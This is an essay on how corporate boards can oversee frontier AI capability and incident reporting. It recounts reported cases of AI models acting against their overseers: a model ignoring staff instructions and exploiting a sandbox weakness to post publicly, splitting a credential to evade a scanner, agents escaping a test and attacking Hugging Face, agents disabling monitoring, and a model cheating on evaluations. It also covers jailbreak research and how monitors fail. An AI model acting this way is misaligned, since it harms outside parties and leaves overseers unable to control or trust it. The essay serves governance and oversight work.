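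In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for posting them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model's sandbox, a closed environment, should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted the results.

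In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

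The pause came too late to prevent the GitHub post. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already used the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. An internal model had therefore affected people outside the company without being released.

OpenAI does not mention its directors in this account. Staff knew about the failures by the time they paused access, so requiring executives to tell the board's committee about any such pause would have been enough to inform it.

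**The attack on Hugging Face.** Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test of their hacking ability. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

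METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it announced this the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Until then, the directors could not have learned this from OpenAI's executives or files, because nobody at OpenAI had put the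 information together.

OpenAI published its post about the long-running model on the same day that it reached this conclusion. In it, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That may well have been true of that model, which had a new monitor, but a director who had read only the post would have missed an attack by other internal models.

The state sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If a court accepts this, it will have found that the company had evidence of the problem before the attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that show a loss of control, according to ITPro.

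No court has tested these claims. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and has pledged stronger safeguards. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Two employees warned top executives about part of the problem months before the attack. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in Business Standard, describes emails in which they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

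The emails show that the question of monitoring had already reached executives, so a director who asked about it could have learned of the dispute months before the attack.

Telling the board may not be enough, though. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, describes separate warnings that staff gave executives and directors, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

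On 20 September a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. In early October the company disclosed that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Any director who had been reassured after July by the promise of better monitoring now had reason to ask whether it worked.

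### Reviews before use

The simplest remedy is to review a model before staff start using it, as OpenAI promised in its November post. This gives directors time to object before the model has access to the company's systems.

OpenAI also wants to extend such reviews to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those that aviation and nuclear companies make. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, since new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as a reactor. It accepts that the process will slow its releases.

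The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so a review held only before internal deployment would have come too late.

A review held before a model is used has to rely on early tests, which can miss a lot, as they did with the long-running model. A second review, after a few weeks of limited use and before more staff get access, would have better evidence. If the committee could see only one of the two, the second would probably be more informative, provided that the first group of users was small and someone was monitoring the model's use.

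### Triggers that do not need a test score

A company can also report to the board whenever a particular event happens. To avoid the circularity in Anthropic's rule, the event should be something that staff can observe without judging how capable the model is. For example, the company could notify the committee when:

- staff outside the development team first get access to a model
- a model first gets access to the internet or to the company's infrastructure
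- a model first runs for more than a day without a person checking its work
- staff pause a model or find that nobody was monitoring it
- another organisation reports an attack that might have come from the company

The last item would have reached OpenAI's directors soon after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, before the company had confirmed its own role. Some of these notices will be false alarms, but a short note that the company is investigating takes little effort to write. Directors who know about an investigation can ask what evidence would settle it.

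Triggers have gaps. Staff can avoid a time limit by splitting a long run into several shorter ones, or keep a model officially in research while half the company uses it. A new ability may also appear without any of these events, for example when an engineer finds a better way to instruct a model already in use. In the invented case, the colleague who tried a better harness one afternoon would not have set off any of the five triggers.

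### Live indicators

Monitoring can reveal problems between reports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December, describes counting signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning to help staff decide whether to continue a training run or change it. According to eWeek, OpenAI's monitors also examine models' reasoning and use of tools in real time.

OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, IT之家 reports. This is an improvement, but someone has to notice a problem before giving the order. During the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, nobody at OpenAI gave the order because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Directors would therefore do better to ask how long the company takes to notice a problem than how quickly it can respond.

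These indicators measure how a model behaves, so they are weak evidence of what it can do. A model could become much better at hacking without misbehaving, and its count would stay at zero. A company would also see a count of zero if a model had disabled the monitor, which is a realistic worry after OpenAI's disclosure in October.

Staff can test the monitor by planting incidents and counting how many it catches, much as OpenAI did when it replayed old sessions. If the monitor catches 19 of 20, the committee has a reason to trust a low incident count, though only for the kinds of incident that somebody thought to plant. Outside evaluators could choose the incidents, so that the team that built the monitor does not also design its test.

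Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Directors and their advisers would then have far more to examine than they do now, but they would be relying on AI models to report on AI models, which brings back the problem of a model interfering with the evidence.

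### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing.

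The summaries go to the state, and the law does not require the company to give its directors a copy. But the company has to write them anyway, so a board committee can ask for copies without creating much extra work. A quarterly summary could reach the committee months before a Risk Report on a six-month cycle.

The summaries may not show accurately what a model can do. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has not assessed a model has nothing to summarise, and one that has underestimated a model will repeat the error in its summary. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The long-running model's unauthorised post on GitHub was important evidence of what the model could do, but it was far below that level.

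Another part of the same law may be more useful to directors. Large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive concerns about their own alleged wrongdoing.

The two OpenAI employees emailed their warnings to executives. If they had used the anonymous channel for a concern that the law covers, the directors should have received it within about three months, along with the executives' reply about the need to release on time. For this to work, staff must know about the channel and trust it. They must also believe in good faith that there is a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act, because the law doesn't cover other concerns.

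### How much reporting a board can use

The objection that boards would be overloaded is stronger when reports come continuously. Suppose a company's monitors check 100,000 sessions a week, two of which involve serious misbehaviour. The monitors catch both, but they also wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. That produces about 102 alarms a week, about 100 of them false. Directors who received every alarm would soon stop reading them and might miss the two real ones.

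Frequent reports also take time from the people who test models and fix problems. A safety team that spends every Friday writing to the board has a fifth less time for that work, and Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests that the quality of the work would suffer.

The objection holds for raw alarms and frequent full evaluations, so a committee should ask for neither. It can ask for short reports on simple facts and longer reports on difficult ones, at different intervals. The following schedule might be reasonable.

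| What the committee receives | When | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that staff have paused a model, that a model has escaped a test environment, or that one has been running without monitoring | Within a day | A paragraph |
| A list of models in training, testing or internal use, with who uses each one, what it can reach and whether anyone monitors it | Every month | One page |
| Serious incidents, the time taken to notice and stop each one, and the share of planted incidents that the monitor caught | Every three months, with the summary for California | Two pages |
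| Capability evaluations with strong elicitation | Every six months, or sooner after a fourfold rise in effective compute | A full report |

Apart from the evaluations, this comes to about 20 pages a year and a few urgent notes, which a committee of four people can read. There will be more urgent notes if the company has more incidents, but the directors need to know about those incidents.

The monthly list is the easiest to get wrong, because a team may forget a model or have a reason to leave it out. Advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips to run, and the company keeps records of which projects use them. An internal auditor can compare those records with the list and ask about any heavy use that the listed models don't account for. This would also find models that staff still count as research although much of the company relies on them.

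In the invented case, the first comparison shows that for six weeks three teams have been using a newer version of the model that broke into the defended network. The new version has internet access, and nobody monitors it. The safety team had not tested it, because everyone assumed it was about as capable as the old one. The committee asks the company to turn on monitoring that day and to test the new version with the better harness before any more staff get access.

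## Revising the picture when abilities are found after release

In the invented case, the safety team tests the newer version of the model with the better harness. The model breaks into the defended network in 6 of 60 attempts, and the company decides to sell access to it over the internet. The directors have an estimated success rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. That estimate reflects only what one team achieved with the model in a few weeks. After the release many more people will try, and some will get further, even if the company never changes the model.

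### How an unchanged model comes to do more

Part of the explanation is the number of attempts. Suppose a dangerous request works once in every 100,000 tries. A team that tries it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it work. If customers make a million such requests a day, about 10 will work.

Falling prices have a similar effect, because the same money buys more attempts. An attacker with $1,000 who pays $50 per attempt can make 20. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 18%. At $5 per attempt, the attacker can make 200, and the chance rises to about 87%.

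People also write better harnesses. A company's testers can try existing harnesses before release, but not the ones people write six months later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. With the model held fixed, the pass rate ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Users can give a model things it lacked, such as new tools or extra training on specialised data. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material in its instructions. A model that narrowly fails at every step of an attack looks safe in a test, but might manage all the steps once a user pastes in a good manual.

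Finally, outsiders learn to get past safeguards. In January 2026 Riegler and colleagues set five copies of a very small model to attack GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The copies shared a memory of which attacks had worked and used the best ones to create new ones. An AI judge rated 33% of the attacks as successful in the first two rounds and 66% on average in the last eight of the 15 rounds, although GPT-4o had not changed. AI judges count too many successes, so one of the researchers read every response that the judge had marked as a success. Of 225 attacks, 103 had produced usable harmful content.

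### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale, which it made public on 26 October 2026, that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic also called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the filed version, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan,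 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic's models now do part of its research, and the filing also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic links this danger to its need to have the best models. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later, and it told investors that overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. A board may therefore have to reconsider one model while it oversees the release of the next two.

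Directors should read these passages with care because lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later lawsuits. They include almost anything that could go wrong, and a warning that something "may" happen doesn't indicate how likely it is. In this filing, the list takes up 93 of 335 pages. The warning about late discovery deserves more weight than most of the others because outsiders have documented cases of it, whereas the warning about speed is a forecast.

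The filing also affects Anthropic's own directors, because US securities law requires a majority of a company's board to sign the registration statement that contains the prospectus. Directors who have signed a warning that abilities may surface after release would find it hard to argue later that a reassuring test result had established what a model could do.

### Abilities that people found later

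In a well-known case from 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested how well models find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was already selling, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. Google researchers then ran the same model in their own harness, Project Naptime. Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. OpenAI had not vouched for Meta's 5% figure, but anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

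Models and testers have both improved since then, so an error that large may be less likely now, but the problem has not gone away. AgentFlow is a system that repeatedly edits a harness in search of a better one. In 2026 its developers combined it with an open-weight model and used it to look for flaws in a web browser in everyday use. Riegler and colleagues report that it found ten previously unknown flaws. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical because they let an attacker break out of the sandbox that separates the browser from the rest of the computer.

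The search ran on 192 specialised chips for seven days, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a criminal gang or a government. The search produced the harness that found the flaws, so the developer could not have tested the model with it before release.

Companies sometimes discover these abilities themselves, as OpenAI did when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is much less likely to prompt such an investigation, because nobody at the company is disappointed by it.

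An ability found after release may also come more from the harness, the software built around a model, than from the model itself. Riegler and colleagues built a harness for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The system found all nine flaws that they had planted in a program. When they removed the parts they had written by hand, such as a collection of prepared attacks, the same model found none of the flaws by a strict measure and two by a lenient one.

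An adviser can check for this by running the new harness with the company's model, an older model and a rival's public model. If all three do equally well, withdrawing one of them will achieve little. If only the company's model succeeds, the directors have learned something about it that the release decision did not take into account.

### New abilities, new behaviour and broken safeguards

Directors are likely to hear very different discoveries all described as "incidents", even though each kind calls for a review of a different decision.

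| What people discover | Example | What the board should look at again |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something that tests suggested it could not | GPT-4 Turbo with Google's harness | Whether the model has reached a capability threshold |
| The model does something that staff knew it could do but did not expect | Anthropic's models entering other organisations' systems during tests | What the model can reach, and who is monitoring it |
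| Outsiders get past the safeguards | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | The safeguards, and who has access |

The suspension of Fable 5 looks at first like a case in which an ability was found after release. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a way round the safeguards.

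As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that these flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. That argument was in Anthropic's interest, but the government plausibly had not learned of a new ability. In April Anthropic had announced that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and AISI had since confirmed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

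Mills reports that four Anthropic models broke into other organisations' real systems during Anthropic's own hacking tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. These incidents mainly concerned the models' behaviour, since Anthropic already knew that they could hack. The company had believed that the test environment was isolated, and it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

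According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found these break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led other companies to search their own systems, and Google and Meta then found cases too. In September Australia's prime minister told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. A board that relies on its own executives to discover such incidents may learn of them after people outside the company do.

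A model's behaviour can also be evidence of its abilities, as when OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox. Whoever sorts the reports should check each time whether the company had predicted from its tests that the model could do what was reported. If not, the directors need to reconsider the capability threshold as well as the monitoring.

### Safety margins

A company can prepare for late discoveries by requiring safeguards before a score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 30%, it could require them from 15%, so that they are already in place if a model turns out to be twice as good as it looked. This would have worked at the start of the invented case, when the first test gave 20% and a better harness would have given 45%.

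The difficulty is choosing the size of the margin. Past underestimates are the obvious guide, but they vary a great deal.

| Comparison of the same model under different conditions | Gain | Score at which a company would have to act, for a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks, tested by Anthropic and by METR | 2.4 times | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public puzzle games, before and after OpenAI changed two settings | 2.9 times | 10% |
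| One model on command-line tasks, with the worst and best ranked harnesses | 4 times | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, with Google's harness and one attempt | 14 times | 2% |

With the threshold at 2%, two successes in 50 attempts would be enough to require safeguards. Many models would need them, so the test would hardly separate the dangerous models from the rest. A company with good testers could reasonably leave out the GPT-4 Turbo case and use a factor of three or four, but it would be guessing that its own tests are better than Meta's were.

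Multiplying a score of zero by any factor still gives zero. If a model failed 30 times in a row, the company would have to apply the factor to the highest success rate still plausible after those failures, which is about 10%. A factor of three raises that to 30%, so even 30 straight failures would not put the model safely below the threshold.

Companies also try to create a margin of time, which Barnett and Thiergart call a safety buffer. Testers look for precursor abilities, which are easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, the company assumes it can keep developing its models for a while before it has to test again.

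Using a precursor ability as a warning can fail if the gap between it and the dangerous ability is smaller than expected. If the dangerous ability appears after a threefold rise in effective compute beyond the precursor, and the company tests after every fourfold rise, one test could find neither ability and the next could find both. The two abilities can also arrive together because they have the same cause. For example, a better way of bringing out a model's skills could improve both at once. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that companies have little evidence for the gap they rely on.

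The outlook is a little better for misuse by outsiders, because evaluators only have to find more of what a model can do than attackers can. Evaluators can test a version without refusals or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, which customers cannot do. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals the model, and state-backed attackers may have more resources than the company's testers. It also does not apply to a model acting against its developers, because the model might use abilities that no tester brought out.

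Wide margins can slow a company down. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Executives will therefore tend to prefer a narrow margin, which is a good reason for the board's committee to approve the margin's size before anyone knows the next model's scores.

### What the board should have in writing before release

A board will recognise a late discovery much more easily if the company has recorded what it expected. Before each major release, the committee could ask for a short paper that lists what the testers did not test and forecasts what outsiders will achieve with the model. In the invented case, the team writes that nobody fine-tuned the model, allowed more than four hours for an attempt or tried it on anything except practice networks. The team forecasts, with 90% confidence, that six months after release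 a skilled outsider will get into the defended network in 5% to 25% of attempts.

The paper should also list the findings that would reopen the decision. These need to be specific enough that an employee can recognise one without first judging how dangerous the model is.

| Finding | What the committee reconsiders |
|---|---|
| Somebody gets a score above the forecast range | Whether the model has reached a threshold |
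| The model succeeds at a task that the paper lists as failed or untested | The threshold, and what else the tests missed |
| A bypass gives ordinary customers dangerous help | The safeguards and who has access |
| Criminals or spies use the model for work that the paper rated as beyond it | All of these, and whom to warn |
| The price of an attempt falls to a tenth, or somebody steals the model | Any forecast that assumed the old price or a secure model |

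The fourth row is realistic. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Investigators who trace such attempts learn what the model did for skilled, hostile users, a situation few tests reproduce. Their findings should go to the team that writes the forecasts as well as to the staff who close accounts.

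One named person should be responsible for telling the committee about any finding on the list. If a whole department is responsible, each member can assume that somebody else has done it. The person should not be one of the executives who approved the release, since they would be reporting their own mistake. At Anthropic, that would exclude the Responsible Scaling Officer. The person also needs a public address that outside researchers can write to. The government's letter about Fable 5 gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and a company can hardly check a finding without them.

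Reports of abilities found after release cannot wait for the next Risk Report. According to The New Republic, California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours when its law takes full effect at the start of 2027. An ability that has not yet harmed anyone may fall outside both laws. The committee could still apply the 72-hour deadline to everything on its list, because directors should not learn about their own model later than a state office does.

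The deadline should apply to telling the committee, not to finishing the investigation, because some reports will be wrong. Riegler and colleagues also ran their 225 attacks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The AI judge rated 40% of them as successful, but the researcher who read those responses found nothing usable. The judge had often given credit for a neatly structured refusal. Only one person read the responses, without recording each decision, so the zero is open to dispute. Two automated graders put the rate at about 5% and 12%, still far below 40%, so a board that acted on the judge's figure would have withdrawn a model for very little reason.

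Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates bypasses from 0 to 4 based on how much ability they add, how broad the gain is, and how easy they are to use and discover. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time. The scale is useful for deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard but is a poor measure of what a model can do. As rival models improve, the same bypass could fall from a 3 to a 0 while the danger to the public stays the same or grows.

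In the invented case, an outside researcher writes to the company five weeks after the release. Using the model in her own harness, she got into a copy of the defended network in 18 of 40 attempts, or 45%, with an interval from about 31% to 60%, all of it above the forecast. The named employee tells the committee the next day, and within two weeks the testers have repeated the researcher's result. The company's previous model succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts in the same harness, so most of the gain depends on the new model. The committee restricts hacking requests to customers the company has vetted and orders a new assessment against the threshold.

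Six months after each release, the team should compare its forecast with what happened. If outsiders have reported nothing, that is weak evidence that the forecast was right, since perhaps nobody tried, so the committee should pay for a fresh test with the best harness available by then. A single miss tells the directors little. But if the team's 90% ranges are well calibrated, the chance of four or more misses in ten independent forecasts is only about 1%. A team with that record is overconfident, and if outsiders exceeded the forecast each time, its elicitation is too weak. Ten forecasts about one model are less informative, because a single bad harness could make them all wrong.

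The company can also use the comparison to set a better safety margin. If outsiders typically reach twice the company's score within six months, a margin of less than a factor of two is too small.

Teams can defeat this procedure by writing vague forecasts, because a range from 0% to 100% can never be wrong. The committee should check how wide the ranges are as well as how many forecasts missed. Lawyers may object that a failed forecast would help anyone who sued the company. That risk is real, but a company that knew the limits of its tests and kept no record of them would not look much better in court.

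### What a board can still do after release

The directors' options after a late discovery depend mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can change the terms of use at any time. It can tighten the filters, close accounts, slow down heavy users, remove access to certain tools or limit the model to customers it has checked. It can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving the government's letter.

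Withdrawing a model cuts off every customer at once, including those who use it to defend their own networks, and Anthropic needed 18 days to get the government's order lifted. Withdrawal also cannot undo an attack or take back instructions that somebody has already saved. A board that has only this option will hesitate to use it, so the committee should ask before release which narrower restrictions the engineers could switch on within a day.

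People who have downloaded an open-weight model can go on using and modifying it, whatever the board later decides. The company can do little more than stop offering the download, warn the organisations most at risk and help them repair the flaws that the model can find. It is in the same position if someone steals a copy of a hosted model.

Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study the model closely and lets defenders use it without depending on the developer. But the directors can decide only once, when they know least about the model. They should therefore ask for a much wider safety margin and for tests that include fine-tuning. They could also have the company sell access to the model for six months before it publishes the weights, and compare the forecast with the outcome while a mistake can still be reversed.

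## Writing uncertain results for directors who are not engineers

In the invented case, the committee has ordered a new assessment of the model because an outside researcher got it into the defended network in 45% of her attempts. Someone must now explain this to the full board. Most directors will read one paragraph about it and never open the logs, so even a good test can leave them with the wrong idea. Testers at METR, AISI and OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2026, with results that no single number or word could describe.

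### Results that do not fit in one number

In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time people need for software tasks that a model solves half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

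| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the test can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

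A director who saw only "11 hours" would think that METR had measured the model properly, and one who saw only "over 270 hours" would think that AI had made an enormous leap, which METR did not believe. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A board summary should begin with that judgment, explain the evidence for it, and add that the direct measurement failed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains the failure with a comparison any director can follow: if a person weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots, the scale is probably broken.

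Small numbers of attempts also make results uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested later, succeeded in 6 of 10.

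Telling a board that the success rate had doubled would overstate the evidence, which was a rise from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the first result and about 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

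Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but in that earlier failure the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first. AISI therefore warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Summarizing this as "the model cannot attack industrial systems" would have been wrong even at the time, and the next version of the model would have made the mistake obvious.

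AISI was equally careful in describing the success. It concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended one. A director can learn from those two sentences what the model did and what would have to be true for the result to apply to a bank.

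When a result is reported without its conditions, readers supply their own. METR's chart of time horizons is famous among investors, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes people studying it for signs that progress is slowing down, that it is speeding up, or that they were right all along. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that alarmed readers overlook that the headline figure is based on a 50% success rate and so leaves out reliability. Even the size of an increase is easy to misread. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

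METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR staff member: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The chart shows a dot at 12 hours, and a reader has to hover over it to see the interval. METR did better in an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave the range first, 75 to 350 minutes, and put the best estimate in brackets after it. With the range first, even a reader in a hurry will remember that the figure is uncertain.

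### What a probability word means to its reader

OpenAI's statements about Astra show how much can depend on a phrase. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before and called the evidence preliminary. Four days later, Tarre's headline, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026), sounded like a forecast. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met it.

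The judgement changed because testers had done more work. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

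"Cannot rule out" gives no probability. A cautious person could use it for a 3% chance or an 80% chance, and a director who read it on 7 August could not tell which OpenAI meant. The phrase worked in this case because OpenAI attached actions to it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses in which Astra acted as an agent, so the directors knew its response without having to interpret the phrase. In a report without such actions, they would have had only the wording to go on.

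Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's forecasting for many years, described this problem in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his analysts had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the same question of his own colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

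Kent proposed defining a few words with numbers. Other institutions have since done the same, but their definitions differ.

| Term | Kent's proposal (1964) | UN climate panel | US intelligence rule (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or probable | 63% to 87% | 66% to 100% | 55% to 80% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20% to 40% | 0% to 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Very unlikely or almost certainly not | 2% to 12% | 0% to 10% | 5% to 20% |

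A director who has worked in government and one who has worked in climate science could look up "unlikely" and find different definitions.

Definitions of probability terms at the back of a report help less than one might hope. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages to read sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and estimate the probabilities the scientists had in mind. The answers were closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the numerical range was printed beside each term, the answers moved closer to the official meaning and people distinguished better between terms. The pattern was much the same in every country.

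Directors will tend to read "very likely" as less certain than the testers meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely than they meant. Reports to the board should therefore give the numbers next to these terms each time, because most directors won't look them up in an appendix.

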